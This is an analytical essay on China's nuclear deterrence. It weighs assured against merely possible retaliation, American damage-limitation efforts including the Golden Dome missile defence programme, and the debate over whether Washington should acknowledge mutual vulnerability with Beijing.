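If the prospect of losing one city would deter an attacker, 20 missiles are a fairly good deterrent against one without defences, because they have an 88 per cent chance of landing at least one warhead. If deterrence takes five warheads, 20 missiles are nearly useless. A hundred missiles meet either standard against an attacker without defences, but defences reduce their chance of landing five warheads to only a little better than even.

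The formula probably overstates how well a small force would do against defences, because *q* varies with the number of surviving missiles. An attacker with 20 interceptors can fire ten at each missile if two survive, but only two at each if ten survive.

### Retaliation that is close to certain

Fravel and Medeiros, two American specialists on China's armed forces, proposed in 2010 that assured retaliation best describes China's approach. They drew on memoirs, leaders' selected works and military textbooks, which showed that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping saw nuclear weapons mainly as a way to deter nuclear attack and resist coercion, and expected a small number of survivable weapons to be enough. But Fravel and Medeiros found no evidence that either man had worked out what this required in practice. Chinese leaders left "survivable" and "unacceptable damage" undefined for decades.

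Assured retaliation was at most China's goal, because the force it built could hardly guarantee it. Fravel and Medeiros cite estimates that China probably had about 75 warheads ten years after its first test, and perhaps 151 in 1985. Its first missile able to reach Washington or Moscow, the DF-5, entered service only in the early 1980s (DF stands for *Dongfeng*, "East Wind", the name of China's land-based ballistic missiles). China reportedly had just four DF-5s in the early 1990s and about 20 later in the decade, all in fixed silos and all needing to be loaded with liquid fuel before launch. Its only missile submarine had never made a deterrent patrol when it went in for a refit in the mid-1990s.

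China came closer to an assured ability to retaliate when it deployed road-mobile, solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles in the mid-2000s. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, described China's aim as the smallest possible force that would still assure retaliation, at a time and place of China's choosing. They read more than sixty articles from a Chinese military journal and interviewed Chinese experts, though no one from the missile force. They expected China to keep its strategy and respond to American improvements by making retaliation more assured, with more missiles and warheads able to reach the continental United States.

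The size of the force a country needs for assured retaliation depends on what "assured" means. If 10 per cent of its missiles survive, a country needs 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of landing at least one warhead, or 59 if defences stop half the survivors. Cunningham and Fravel also say that China does not plan to use its whole force in one massive retaliatory strike, and holding some weapons back requires more survivors.

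### Retaliation that is only possible

Wu sets a severe test for assured retaliation: some weapons must survive and reach the enemy even if the attack comes without warning on an ordinary day. Wu lists four ways to pass it: building a great many weapons, keeping at least one very quiet submarine at sea at all times, keeping silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or keeping mobile missiles constantly moving at random. In 2013 China did none of these. It had about 240 warheads and kept them off alert, and its mobile missiles spent peacetime in their garrisons. Wu (2011) had found in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* that China's newest missile submarine, the Type 094, was noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water.

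China relied instead on first-strike uncertainty. The political scientist Devin Hagerty introduced the term in the 1990s to explain why India and Pakistan, with small and unsophisticated arsenals, might still deter each other. Wu treats it as the probability that an attacker would suffer nuclear retaliation, which is 1 − (1 − *sq*)^*N* in the formula above. Avery Goldstein argued in 2000 that China could deter much stronger powers in this way. Wu agrees that uncertainty can deter but thinks Goldstein too optimistic, because the chance of retaliation may be too low to deter anyone. Wu asks "how uncertain is enough?" in place of the Cold War question of how many weapons are enough.

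Wu quotes the rule of thumb of Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, that a 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation would deter the Russians but reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent. Healey was referring to America's willingness to fight for Europe, but the same percentages can be applied to missile survival. For 20 missiles facing no defences, a 5 per cent chance of retaliation requires each missile to have only about one chance in 400 of surviving, while a 95 per cent chance requires about one in seven.

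But a risk that deters in peacetime may not deter in a crisis. At a 10 per cent survival rate, a leader considering a peacetime attack on those 20 missiles compares an average of two incoming warheads with none if there is no attack. A leader convinced that all 20 are about to be launched compares two with 20, and may see a first strike as a way to save cities. An American president who believes China's no-first-use pledge has no reason to expect such a launch.

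### Looking for the threshold in China's history

Wu tried to find the threshold by asking when governments began to believe that China could retaliate. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border, and Soviet leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons against China. China then had two H-6 bombers, copies of a 1950s Soviet design, and a small number of DF-2 missiles, which had to be launched within hours of fuelling. Neither government seems to have thought that these weapons could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. A former Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Moscow did not then fear China's nuclear potential. When the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart, Kosygin, that September, he promised that China would resist a preventive war "to the end" but did not mention nuclear retaliation.

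China's conventional strategy of "people's war" seems to have worried Moscow more. Wu (2013), in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, cites the memoirs of a Soviet diplomat who defected. According to the memoirs, Soviet leaders expected a large attack on China to lead to a world war and a limited one to start an endless guerrilla war.

In 1974 American intelligence analysts credited China with a "modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". China had by then deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile with a range of 2,650 kilometres, but had only about 25 of them. Each needed at least four hours of preparation before launch and travelled with a column of service trucks. Wu is surprised that such a poor weapon was enough to change foreign opinion. He thinks foreign governments will believe a country can retaliate once it has mobile missiles that can reach valuable targets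 and makes some effort to hide them.

China's own leaders took about ten years longer to be convinced, with good reason. The Second Artillery, China's missile force, first launched a missile without outside technicians in a 1977 exercise. Until the early 1980s, it was unable to operate its missiles for about six months every year after experienced soldiers left the service. It went on combat duty in 1984, when China had about 110 DF-3s, eight longer-range DF-4s and two DF-5s. Foreign analysts could see that China had deployed missiles but had no good way of telling whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the worst. Wu thinks this gap in perception helped stability, because a country that overrates its opponent's ability to retaliate will be more cautious.

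This history is better evidence of what governments believed than of what deterred them. Wu had the American estimate from 1974 but no Soviet one, and inferred Moscow's view partly from an article that a Russian colonel published twenty years later. The American analysts were judging China's ability to hit the Soviet Union, since no Chinese missile could yet reach the continental United States. If the prospect of a guerrilla war restrained the Soviet Union in 1969, it could have done so in 1974 too, even without the DF-3.

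The gap in perception arose because China knew more than its opponents did about the state of its missiles. The gap could be reversed if an attacker secretly learned to track those missiles, because the attacker would then know more than China about their chances of survival. China would then be the one to overrate its deterrent.

### Hiding the number, then moving the missiles

Concealment can do more for a small force than extra missiles can. If the attacker knows where ten missiles are and each has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives. A single missile that the attacker has overlooked will almost certainly survive. If American planners put the chance of having missed a missile at 20 per cent, they have to accept roughly a 20 per cent risk of retaliation however good their weapons are, unless missile defences can stop the missile.

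China's secrecy left outsiders unsure even how many warheads it had. In 2020 the Pentagon published its first precise estimate, in the "low-200s". According to the Atlantic Council (2021), most earlier estimates by scholars and think tanks had been about 50 per cent higher. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* (2020) compared the figure with its own estimate of 290 for the same period and suggested that the Pentagon might have left out warheads that were not yet operational.

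Wu estimated from China's production of bomb material that the country had 200 to 300 warheads, far fewer than the thousands a few analysts believed it had. About 1.8 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 450 warheads at 4 kilograms each, and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for 640 at 25 kilograms each. Wu's estimate was lower because it allowed for material held in reserve. Outsiders could therefore work out the rough size of the arsenal despite the secrecy, but it was harder to work out where the weapons were, which matters more to an attacker.

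When missiles can move, an attacker's information about where they are goes out of date. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping spoke of using modern weapons to fight a guerrilla war, and China's missiles gradually became better suited to it. The DF-21, which China first launched from a truck in 1985, used solid fuel and needed much less preparation than the DF-3, but it could fly only 1,700 kilometres. China's first road-mobile missiles of intercontinental range, the DF-31 and DF-31A, became operational around 2007.

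Wu used Chinese press reports to reconstruct how the force would operate. The missiles stay in underground facilities in peacetime. If China has warning that an attack is being prepared, crews drive them out to hiding places and later to launch sites, stopping to camouflage the vehicles whenever a satellite is due overhead. If there is no warning, the crews wait out the attack underground and then come out to fire.

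Iraq had some success with similar methods in the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that they destroyed any mobile launchers. Wu warns against assuming that China's launchers would be equally safe, because the United States puts far more peacetime effort into watching China's nuclear forces than it did into watching Iraq's missiles.

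Some in China have been more confident. Liu (2020), in *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, reported on a speech by Wang Xiangsui, a retired senior colonel. Wang cited unnamed American assessments in which only one Chinese warhead survives a first strike and reaches the United States, and called them "clearly nonsense". Wang pointed to new missiles, protected waters for submarines and a tunnel network that state media put at 5,000 kilometres. But even Wang described the effect on American planners as "increasing uncertainties", which is closer to Wu's standard than to assured retaliation.

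### Weapons that fail together

The formula treats each missile's survival as a separate event, and real missiles share a great deal. If a single failure, such as the loss of the only working link to the launch crews, has a probability *c* of disabling the whole force, the chance that nothing arrives becomes:

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *sq*)^*N*

With *c* at 10 per cent, a 10 per cent survival rate and no defences, this is about 21 per cent for 20 missiles, just over 10 per cent for 100, and still 10 per cent for 1,000. Once a force is fairly large, adding a second communications link can help more than adding another hundred missiles.

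China's force had several weak points of this kind. In the decades that Fravel and Medeiros studied, it depended mainly on radio equipment that a first strike could disable, and it had no system for detecting incoming missiles. Storing warheads separately was another weak point. According to Wu, China's mobile missiles could fire only from sites that crews had surveyed in advance, so an attacker that destroyed all the sites would not need to find the missiles. An attacker could also collapse the entrances to a tunnel and trap every launcher inside. A DF-21 unit needed six vehicles, which made it easier to spot than a lone truck.

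A breakthrough in tracking would also affect many missiles at once. If an attacker thinks a new sensor is equally likely to find every launcher or to fail and leave 20 per cent of them surviving, the average survival rate is still 10 per cent. But for a force of 100 missiles, the chance that none survives rises from below 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent. If the sensor fails, about 20 missiles survive, rather than the ten the attacker would otherwise have expected. A shared weakness thus makes a first strike more of a gamble, which might deter a cautious leader but tempt a desperate one.

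Recent conventional attacks show how quickly a retaliatory force can be weakened. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how Israel combined intelligence, covert operations and conventional forces to weaken Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. It concludes that China's newer silos leave its force much more vulnerable than the number of missiles suggests. The comparison with Iran is limited because Israel reduced Iranian retaliation without ending it, which is tolerable when the missiles carry conventional warheads but might not be if even one were nuclear.

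### The sceptical view

Lieber and Press pointed to decades of improvement in American missile accuracy, stealth bombers and submarine tracking. They concluded that Washington had deliberately sought the ability to disarm its nuclear rivals and might keep a decisive advantage for a decade or more. Wu objected that they assumed perfect intelligence, which no country has.

The disagreement depends on how much the United States knew in 2006 about roughly 20 DF-5 silos, which held the only Chinese missiles able to reach the American mainland. If it had located all of them and could destroy each with 99 per cent reliability, its chance of destroying them all was about 82 per cent. At 95 per cent reliability the chance was 36 per cent, and if it had overlooked one silo, the chance was close to zero. Locating every one of a few fixed silos is less far-fetched than locating every mobile missile,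 and Wu conceded in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that American satellites might find silos that do not show up in public images. But even an 82 per cent chance of success means nearly one chance in five of losing at least one American city, and it is hard to think of a peacetime goal worth that risk.

The sceptics have a stronger argument about threats than about attacks. A country that might be able to disarm its opponent could expect the opponent to back down first in a crisis. Henry Kissinger said in August 1971 that the United States had some ability to disarm China and, while it lasted, could use it to "regulate their actions in local situations", according to minutes that Wu quotes. But Kissinger had secretly visited Beijing the month before to open relations, so Washington was pursuing a different policy. In a 2019 Brookings paper, Caitlin Talmadge suggests that a belief in such bargaining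 advantages, right or wrong, is probably why the United States finds China's efforts to protect its weapons threatening.

Scholars have since extended the dispute to the "nuclear revolution", the theory that mutual deterrence makes nuclear-armed states compete less and fight each other less often. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four books that reject the theory and expect competition to continue. It finds that parts of the books' own arguments point to pressures that limit competition. This suggests that small forces may prevent wars without preventing arms races, whereas asymmetric strategic stability is supposed to prevent both.

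### The 2020 exchange model

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) tested the earlier argument with a simplified nuclear exchange model, which traces both sides' forces through an attack and the response to it to estimate how much retaliation the victim could manage. Wu applied the model to China's position against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu concluded that China's ability to retaliate had been and remained "far from assured", and that China's criterion for effective deterrence was therefore very low.

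The 1984 case is the most useful for this conclusion. The Second Artillery went on combat duty that year, and according to *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Chinese leaders began to trust their deterrent. If the model is right, they trusted it even though they could not count on being able to retaliate. The two American cases cover the arrival of China's road-mobile intercontinental missiles in about 2007. The missiles improved the force but did not make retaliation certain.

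But a model of survivability cannot by itself show what standard a government has set. China might have been content with uncertain retaliation, or it might have wanted more certainty but been unable to get it. Fravel and Medeiros give evidence for both. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval from 1966 to 1976, left the armed forces without the expertise to plan nuclear operations, and secrecy kept officials from discussing them. Yet China had enough bomb material for a larger arsenal and did not build one. The best evidence that China's standard was low comes from Wu, who points out that it could have made retaliation more likely by putting its missiles on alert, without building any new weapons, and chose not to.

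### Why possible retaliation may have been enough

Two countries are mutually vulnerable if neither can prevent the other from retaliating. Wu's evidence suggests that the United States and the Soviet Union might well have prevented China from retaliating, but they could not have been confident of this beforehand, and a leader deciding whether to attack needs that confidence. So when the two forces are unequal, the definition makes sense only if "cannot prevent" means "cannot count on preventing".

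On the weaker reading, mutual vulnerability is a matter of degree and depends on what the stronger side believes. Two American presidents given the same 12 per cent chance of escaping retaliation could decide differently. Mutual vulnerability could also weaken without China losing any missiles, if the United States learned more about where they were.

The formula multiplies *s* by *q*, so halving either has the same effect. But American leaders are mainly unsure how many Chinese missiles would survive, while Chinese leaders also have to guess how well American missile defences would work. Wu points out that the historical threshold comes from a time when China faced no such defences. With them, the threshold depends on both survival and interception, and neither government knows where it lies.

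The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, a summary of a talk Wu gave on the exchange model, offers the nuclear taboo as one of two explanations for China's relaxed attitude. Li and Nie also invoked the taboo. If using nuclear weapons first would be a political disaster for the attacker, a modest risk of retaliation may be enough to deter a first strike. The taboo offers less protection against conventional weapons, which might destroy Chinese missiles without violating the taboo.

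The other explanation is that China's leaders put political control ahead of survivability. Keeping warheads away from missiles makes an accidental or unauthorised launch much less likely, but a surprise attack could catch the force unready. China's 2008 defence white paper said that the missile force would go on alert if the country came under nuclear threat, so the arrangement depends on noticing the threat in time. It also depends on leaders being willing to delay retaliation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) reports that Chinese leaders seem to think deterrence does not require high alert in peacetime, and that China would not have to retaliate at once. A country prepared to wait days can recover buried missiles and repair its communications if its leaders and some of its crews survive.

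Wu says American planners respond to uncertainty by building more weapons to cover every possibility, whereas China relies on uncertainty so that it can build fewer. That description fitted an arsenal of about 240 warheads better than it fits today's 620. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, calls China's nuclear restraint a myth that hides the dangers of its expansion. But a government can keep the same standard and need more weapons to meet it, so the larger force does not prove that the old standard was never real. In the talk on the exchange model, Wu expected American counterforce and missile defence to lead China to build better weapons and, if necessary, more of them.

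## American damage limitation and the debate over accepting vulnerability

No American government has formally accepted mutual vulnerability with China, and the United States has several ways to try to avoid it. Glaser and Fetter describe an all-out war in which American forces would attack China's missiles and submarines, along with the command and control China needs to launch its missiles. The United States would then use interceptors to try to stop any missiles China still managed to fire.

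It is less clear how much damage the United States would have to prevent for damage limitation to be worthwhile. Glaser and Fetter counted about 45 Chinese missiles able to reach American cities in 2015, with the destructive power of 45 to 90 one-megaton warheads. By McNamara's standard, the United States could deny China assured destruction by eliminating about half of that, which they judged well within its capability. But the other half could still kill tens of millions of Americans, so mutual vulnerability would remain even without MAD. For this reason, they consider McNamara's standard a poor guide. Its lenient definition of success was adequate for him because the United States could not meet even that one against the Soviet Union.

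### Strikes on land

The United States keeps roughly 1,350 nuclear warheads on deployed land-based and submarine-launched missiles. The US Navy has made many of these warheads more effective against hardened targets by fitting one type of submarine warhead with a fuze that detonates it above the target when it would otherwise overshoot. Hans Kristensen and two colleagues estimated in 2017 that the fuze roughly tripled the destructive power of the American missile force against hardened targets.

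Li Bin and Wu Riqiang argue in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis‑à‑vis China* (2024) that the number of American warheads is not China's main problem. They judge American programmes by their potential effect on China's ability to retaliate, rather than by their stated purpose. They reason that the United States already has more than enough warheads for every Chinese weapon it can find, and that extra warheads do not help against weapons it cannot find. Even if either country halved its arsenal, they say, the situation would not change much. American damage limitation therefore depends more on intelligence than on the size of the arsenal.

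This argument is persuasive for mobile missiles but less so for silos. An attacker that fires two warheads at each of 300 silos uses 600 warheads, nearly half of those the United States has on deployed missiles. So warhead numbers start to matter again if China builds enough fixed targets.

Conventional weapons could destroy some of China's nuclear forces without breaking the nuclear taboo. Cruise missiles and bombs can destroy a mobile launcher or block a tunnel entrance as surely as a nuclear warhead can, if they arrive in time and hit the right place. They are much less reliable against silos, and aircraft would first have to get through Chinese air defences. In June 2025 American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 13-tonne bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites whose locations were well known. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear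 Landscape* (2026), American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into giving up its programme have not yet succeeded. A first strike on China would have to be much more effective, and its targets would include mobile launchers that could retaliate if they survived.

The United States could also weaken China's nuclear force without meaning to. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead and can reach American bases on Guam. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would have good reasons to attack DF-26 launchers, radars and communications, and they might not know which launchers had nuclear warheads. Chinese leaders watching these losses might conclude that a disarming attack had begun. Glaser and Fetter include inadvertent nuclear escalation among the dangers of a damage-limitation strategy, but any large conventional war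 against China would carry much of this danger.

Since the late 1990s, the United States has tried to put radars in orbit that can track moving missile launchers in any weather. These radars use the Doppler effect. An echo from a vehicle moving towards or away from the satellite returns at a slightly different frequency, and the system filters out echoes whose frequency has not changed. Li and Wu describe designs from around 2000 with about twenty satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, each able to follow a missile truck for more than ten minutes before handing it over to the next. The antennas proved very difficult to build, and the United States had not deployed such a system when Li and Wu wrote, though it had renewed the effort. The method also misses parked trucks, because they produce no change in frequency.

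### Submarines

China's missile submarines are hampered by geography as well as noise. To reach the open Pacific, they must pass through gaps in the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The United States and its allies control much of the land beside these gaps and can place listening devices on the seabed. During the Cold War, long-range American hydrophones lost much of their reach as Soviet submarines became quieter, so the US Navy added shorter-range sensors at chokepoints. Li and Wu expect a similar sequence with China. As Chinese submarines improve, the United States would no longer be able to locate them from far away but could still detect those that pass directly over a sensor.

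A submarine whose missiles have a long enough range does not have to make the passage into open water. The JL-2, an older Chinese submarine-launched missile, has a reported range of 7,200 kilometres and cannot hit the continental United States from the Chinese coast. The Pentagon says the newer JL-3 can. Li and Wu put the JL-3's range at 9,700 kilometres, which would barely cover the north-western United States from the waters near Qingdao. Chinese commanders therefore have to choose between keeping submarines in protected waters, where few targets are in range, and sending them into open water, where they can reach more targets but face more danger.

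The US Navy can also station an attack submarine outside a Chinese port to follow a missile submarine when it leaves. The attack submarine must be quieter than its target and stay close enough to hear it without being heard, which becomes dangerous when both are quiet. Trailing does not reduce China's force in peacetime, but it allows the United States to sink the missile submarine at the start of a war.

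Li and Wu explain how submarine hunting and missile defence support each other. If a Chinese submarine is noisy, the United States can try to sink it before it fires. If American forces know only roughly where the submarine is, they can send ships with interceptors to the area. If they don't know where it is at all, homeland missile defence must deal with all of its missiles. American warning radars and interceptors mainly face north, so a submarine in the South Pacific could fire from a direction they cover poorly.

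### Interceptors for the survivors

The main American defence against intercontinental missiles has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to hit incoming warheads in space. The Pentagon has planned to increase the number to 64. Washington built the system against North Korea, but Chinese missiles would approach from a similar direction. Li and Wu assume that the United States would fire four interceptors at each warhead, so 64 could engage only 16 warheads, which would matter mainly after a first strike.

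Interceptors can miss. Suppose that ten Chinese warheads survive and that each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target, a rate invented for illustration. If the United States fires four interceptors at each warhead and the misses are independent, it has about a 52 per cent chance of stopping all ten. China could lower that chance with decoys such as warhead-shaped balloons, which cost far less than interceptors. If it adds ten decoys that American sensors cannot tell from warheads, the same 40 interceptors allow only two shots at each object, and the chance of stopping every warhead falls to about 6 per cent.

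Much therefore depends on whether American sensors can recognise decoys. Li and Wu point out that radars in front of an incoming warhead see only its front, so China could make decoys that look right only from that side. In 2017 the United States deployed a radar in South Korea as part of THAAD, a defence against shorter-range missiles. It would see the front of a North Korean warhead attacking South Korea but the back of a Chinese warhead heading for America. China could make the backs of its decoys match too, at additional cost. Existing radars are good at measuring distance, while an interceptor's infrared sensor is good at telling left from right, so it is hard to match the warhead in the radar's data to the same object in the sensor's. A radar that Washington planned for Hawaii would have helped by viewing the targets from the side, but the project ran into delays.

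Li and Wu make a stronger case for the direction of the pressure on China than for its size. They do not estimate how many Chinese weapons would survive if all these programmes worked, and several had worked badly or not at all. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) note in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seven decades. In that time, no system has been shown to be able to intercept even one missile or warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. But the programmes Li and Wu describe last for decades, and Chinese planners have to consider how good they might become.

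### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence against missile attacks of every kind from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The programme, now called Golden Dome, is supposed to combine weapons on the ground, at sea and in space. Its biggest technical departure is the space-based interceptor, which would hit a missile during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while its engines burn. A hit at this stage destroys all the missile's warheads and decoys together. Interceptors on land or at sea cannot get close enough to missiles launched from deep inside China, but interceptors in orbit pass overhead.

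Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are out of range of any given missile launch. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of proposals for Congress, designed a hypothetical system to match Trump's order and estimated that it would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for about 70 per cent of the acquisition cost. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, the design needs 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. Atmospheric drag at such low altitudes would limit each satellite's life to five years, so the Pentagon would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year.

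For that money, the space layer could engage ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. That is 780 satellites for each missile. If the cost rises in proportion, defending against one more simultaneous launch would require about $17 billion in satellites, which the Pentagon would have to replace every five years. China could buy another missile for a small fraction of that, or attack a few satellites to open a gap.

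The comparison is less favourable to China after a first strike. With ten missiles left, China could not overwhelm such a layer even by firing them all at once, which would require working communications. Lamb and Grego say that some experts who accept that the United States cannot stop a major attack favour a smaller defence instead. One attack it would face is a "ragged retaliation", meaning a weak and poorly coordinated response from a country whose forces have already been hit, such as a Chinese second strike.

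The Pentagon has been planning something narrower than Trump's order describes. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports on a September speech by General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to protect against small attacks by rogue states and against decapitation, a surprise attack on national leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technologies. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimators misunderstand the design, though the Pentagon refused to brief the CBO on it. Twelve contractors passed ground tests for the space-based interceptor in August, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

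Funding may limit Golden Dome sooner than physics does. In July 2025 Congress approved $24 billion for missile defence, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors, through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Guetlein warned in August 2026 that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In a draft bill that November, Republican-led Senate appropriators cut a request for another $17 billion. They thought reliance on reconciliation threatened the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the same month that work was continuing with money the programme had already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden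 Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

China's government accuses Washington of openly abandoning strategic stability. In a joint statement in May 2025, Beijing and Moscow called the American missile defence programme "deeply destabilizing" and said the programme rejected the link between offensive and defensive weapons on which the ABM Treaty was based. The accusation fairly describes Trump's order, which names peer adversaries as targets of the defence and calls for the United States to keep its own second strike secure. Together, these aims would end American vulnerability while leaving China vulnerable.

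The accusation fits the actual programme less well. Hu Gaochen considered defences around a capital or command centre stabilising, and protecting leaders from decapitation could be one such defence. But sensors and software built for the first stage could later serve a nationwide defence. According to Chomsky's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*, the CBO thought such a system might deter small attacks or lead an opponent to plan larger ones.

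### What Washington has said about China

The Obama administration promised in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review to seek strategic stability with China, but it did not say whether it would accept growing vulnerability to Chinese retaliation or try to keep the ability to destroy most of China's force. Chinese experts told Roberts that if Washington could not answer such a simple question, "something must be seriously wrong in the relationship" (quoted in Glaser and Fetter).

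The administration was clearer about missile defence, saying in a separate review the same year that its homeland interceptors could not cope with a large Chinese attack and were not intended to affect the strategic balance with China. But its 2013 guidance required nuclear planners to keep significant counterforce capabilities, much as earlier administrations had against the Soviet Union.

The first Trump administration kept most of this. In its 2018 nuclear review, it said that if deterrence failed, it would try to end a war with as little damage as possible to the United States and its allies. In its 2019 missile defence review, it relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia's and China's large missile forces, but when Trump presented the review, he promised to destroy any missile launched at the United States from anywhere. The Biden administration wrote in 2022 that homeland defences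 were neither intended nor able to defeat Chinese intercontinental missiles. It did not use the words "mutual vulnerability" about China either.

For fifteen years, Washington in effect told Beijing that the United States was vulnerable and that its interceptors would not change this. Trump's 2025 order dropped that disclaimer. Chinese analysts such as Li and Wu had never trusted it, because they judged the missile defense system by its design. By that standard, the new wording should make little difference, since it does not improve the interceptors. But Chinese planners can learn from it how far the United States would like its defenses to go.

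Officials in the current administration describe China as approaching nuclear equality with the United States. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, collects several of their statements for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces and missile defences. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, wrote that the United States could soon face "not one, but two, nuclear peers". Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that Beijing was building rapidly towards parity. If these officials are right, American damage limitation against China will become about as difficult as it was against the Soviet Union.

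According to Perry World House, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of war for policy, has emphasised "rationally employable, limited options" for managing nuclear escalation in a conventional war between great powers. A government plans for limited nuclear use mainly when it could not bear an unlimited war. Colby therefore seems to assume that America is vulnerable, while Golden Dome is supposed to end that vulnerability. A Chinese reader could see both as preparation for fighting a nuclear war.

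The administration has meanwhile used friendlier language with Xi Jinping. In September 2026 Trump and Xi again agreed to build a constructive relationship of strategic stability (Swaine and Anderson, 2026, *From Zero-Sum Competition to Constructive Strategic Stability*). Williams writes that the administration also wanted denuclearisation on the agenda for talks with Xi and Vladimir Putin in November, and urges it to use such talks to prepare for arms control among the three countries (2026, *Trilateral "Denuclearization"*). None of this commits the United States to refrain from undermining China's second-strike capability.

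### The case for accepting vulnerability

Glaser and Fetter argue that the United States should stop trying to preserve or improve its ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. They first consider the possible benefits of that ability: saving lives in an all-out war, strengthening deterrence of attacks on the United States and its allies, improving America's bargaining position in a crisis, and reassuring allies who might otherwise build their own nuclear weapons.

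They doubt that the United States could keep the ability to limit damage for long, because China was deploying more mobile missiles. They admit this depends on how China operates the missiles and whether the United States finds a reliable way to track them. They mainly argue that the benefits would be small even if the technology worked. In their view, American and allied conventional forces, especially Japan's, should be able to stop China from winning a major war in the region. A large conventional war could also turn nuclear without anyone planning it, and this risk helps deter China whether or not the United States can limit the damage.

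They see major drawbacks in pursuing damage limitation. If China's leaders fear a disarming strike, they may give commanders more freedom to launch, which raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. They may also use a few nuclear weapons early, while they still can. The competition would reinforce China's belief that the United States wants to dominate East Asia, which could make a crisis more likely. Radar satellites and nationwide defences would also be very expensive.

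The United States and China can both have a secure second strike, since an American submarine hiding in the ocean does not make a Chinese one less secure. But the United States can limit damage to itself only to the extent that it weakens China's ability to retaliate. Glaser and Fetter expect competition to taper off if Washington gives up damage limitation.

Other writers put more weight on talking to Beijing. Perkovich (2022), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, wants Washington to acknowledge mutual vulnerability "as a fact and necessary policy" and keep inviting China to talks. Neither government has explained what it would mean by vulnerability or stability, so he offers definitions for the two governments to criticise. Zhao (2022), in *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China*, warns that the competition will get worse if China feels compelled to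 build forces for escalation management, which are weapons it could use in small numbers to control how a war develops, rather than only to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Two of Glaser and Fetter's premises look weaker now than they did in 2016. China's conventional forces have grown greatly since then, so it is harder to be confident that the United States and Japan would win without nuclear threats. It is also uncertain whether American restraint would have slowed China's nuclear buildup. In a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Tong Zhao found experts divided over whether American weapons or the political relationship mainly drove the buildup. Chinese officials were increasingly telling Americans that the two countries had to stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. If politics matters more, giving up some interceptors would achieve little by itself.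 It might still help as a political signal, since missile defence makes China more suspicious of American military intentions than anything else does, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks.

The argument that damage limitation is not feasible has held up better, because China's larger force has made it harder to achieve. The larger force also makes the value of an American concession harder to judge, because as the United States becomes less able to disarm China, it loses less by acknowledging this and China gains less.

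### The case against

Matthew Costlow, an analyst at NIPP, and others associated with the institute argue that Washington should not acknowledge mutual vulnerability. They think doing so could embolden China in a conventional conflict, unsettle Japan and South Korea, and get the United States nothing in return. They accept that China can hurt the United States but do not think this obliges Washington to endorse that vulnerability or stop trying to reduce it.

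The objection that China would give nothing in return has some recent support. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials had wanted Washington to acknowledge mutual vulnerability for years, but they had not offered to limit their own forces in exchange. Once Washington had given the acknowledgement, it would also be hard to use as leverage again. Perkovich wants it given at the start to show good faith, whereas Roberts would negotiate over it, weighing a statement against what China did in return and how American allies would react.

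Both approaches may overrate a statement accepting vulnerability. A president can easily repudiate a predecessor's statement, and Chinese analysts who dismissed fifteen years of assurances about missile defence would probably discount this one too. The ABM Treaty persuaded Moscow because it limited what the United States could build. An American commitment to similar limits would be worth more to China than a statement, which would strengthen the case for demanding something in exchange.

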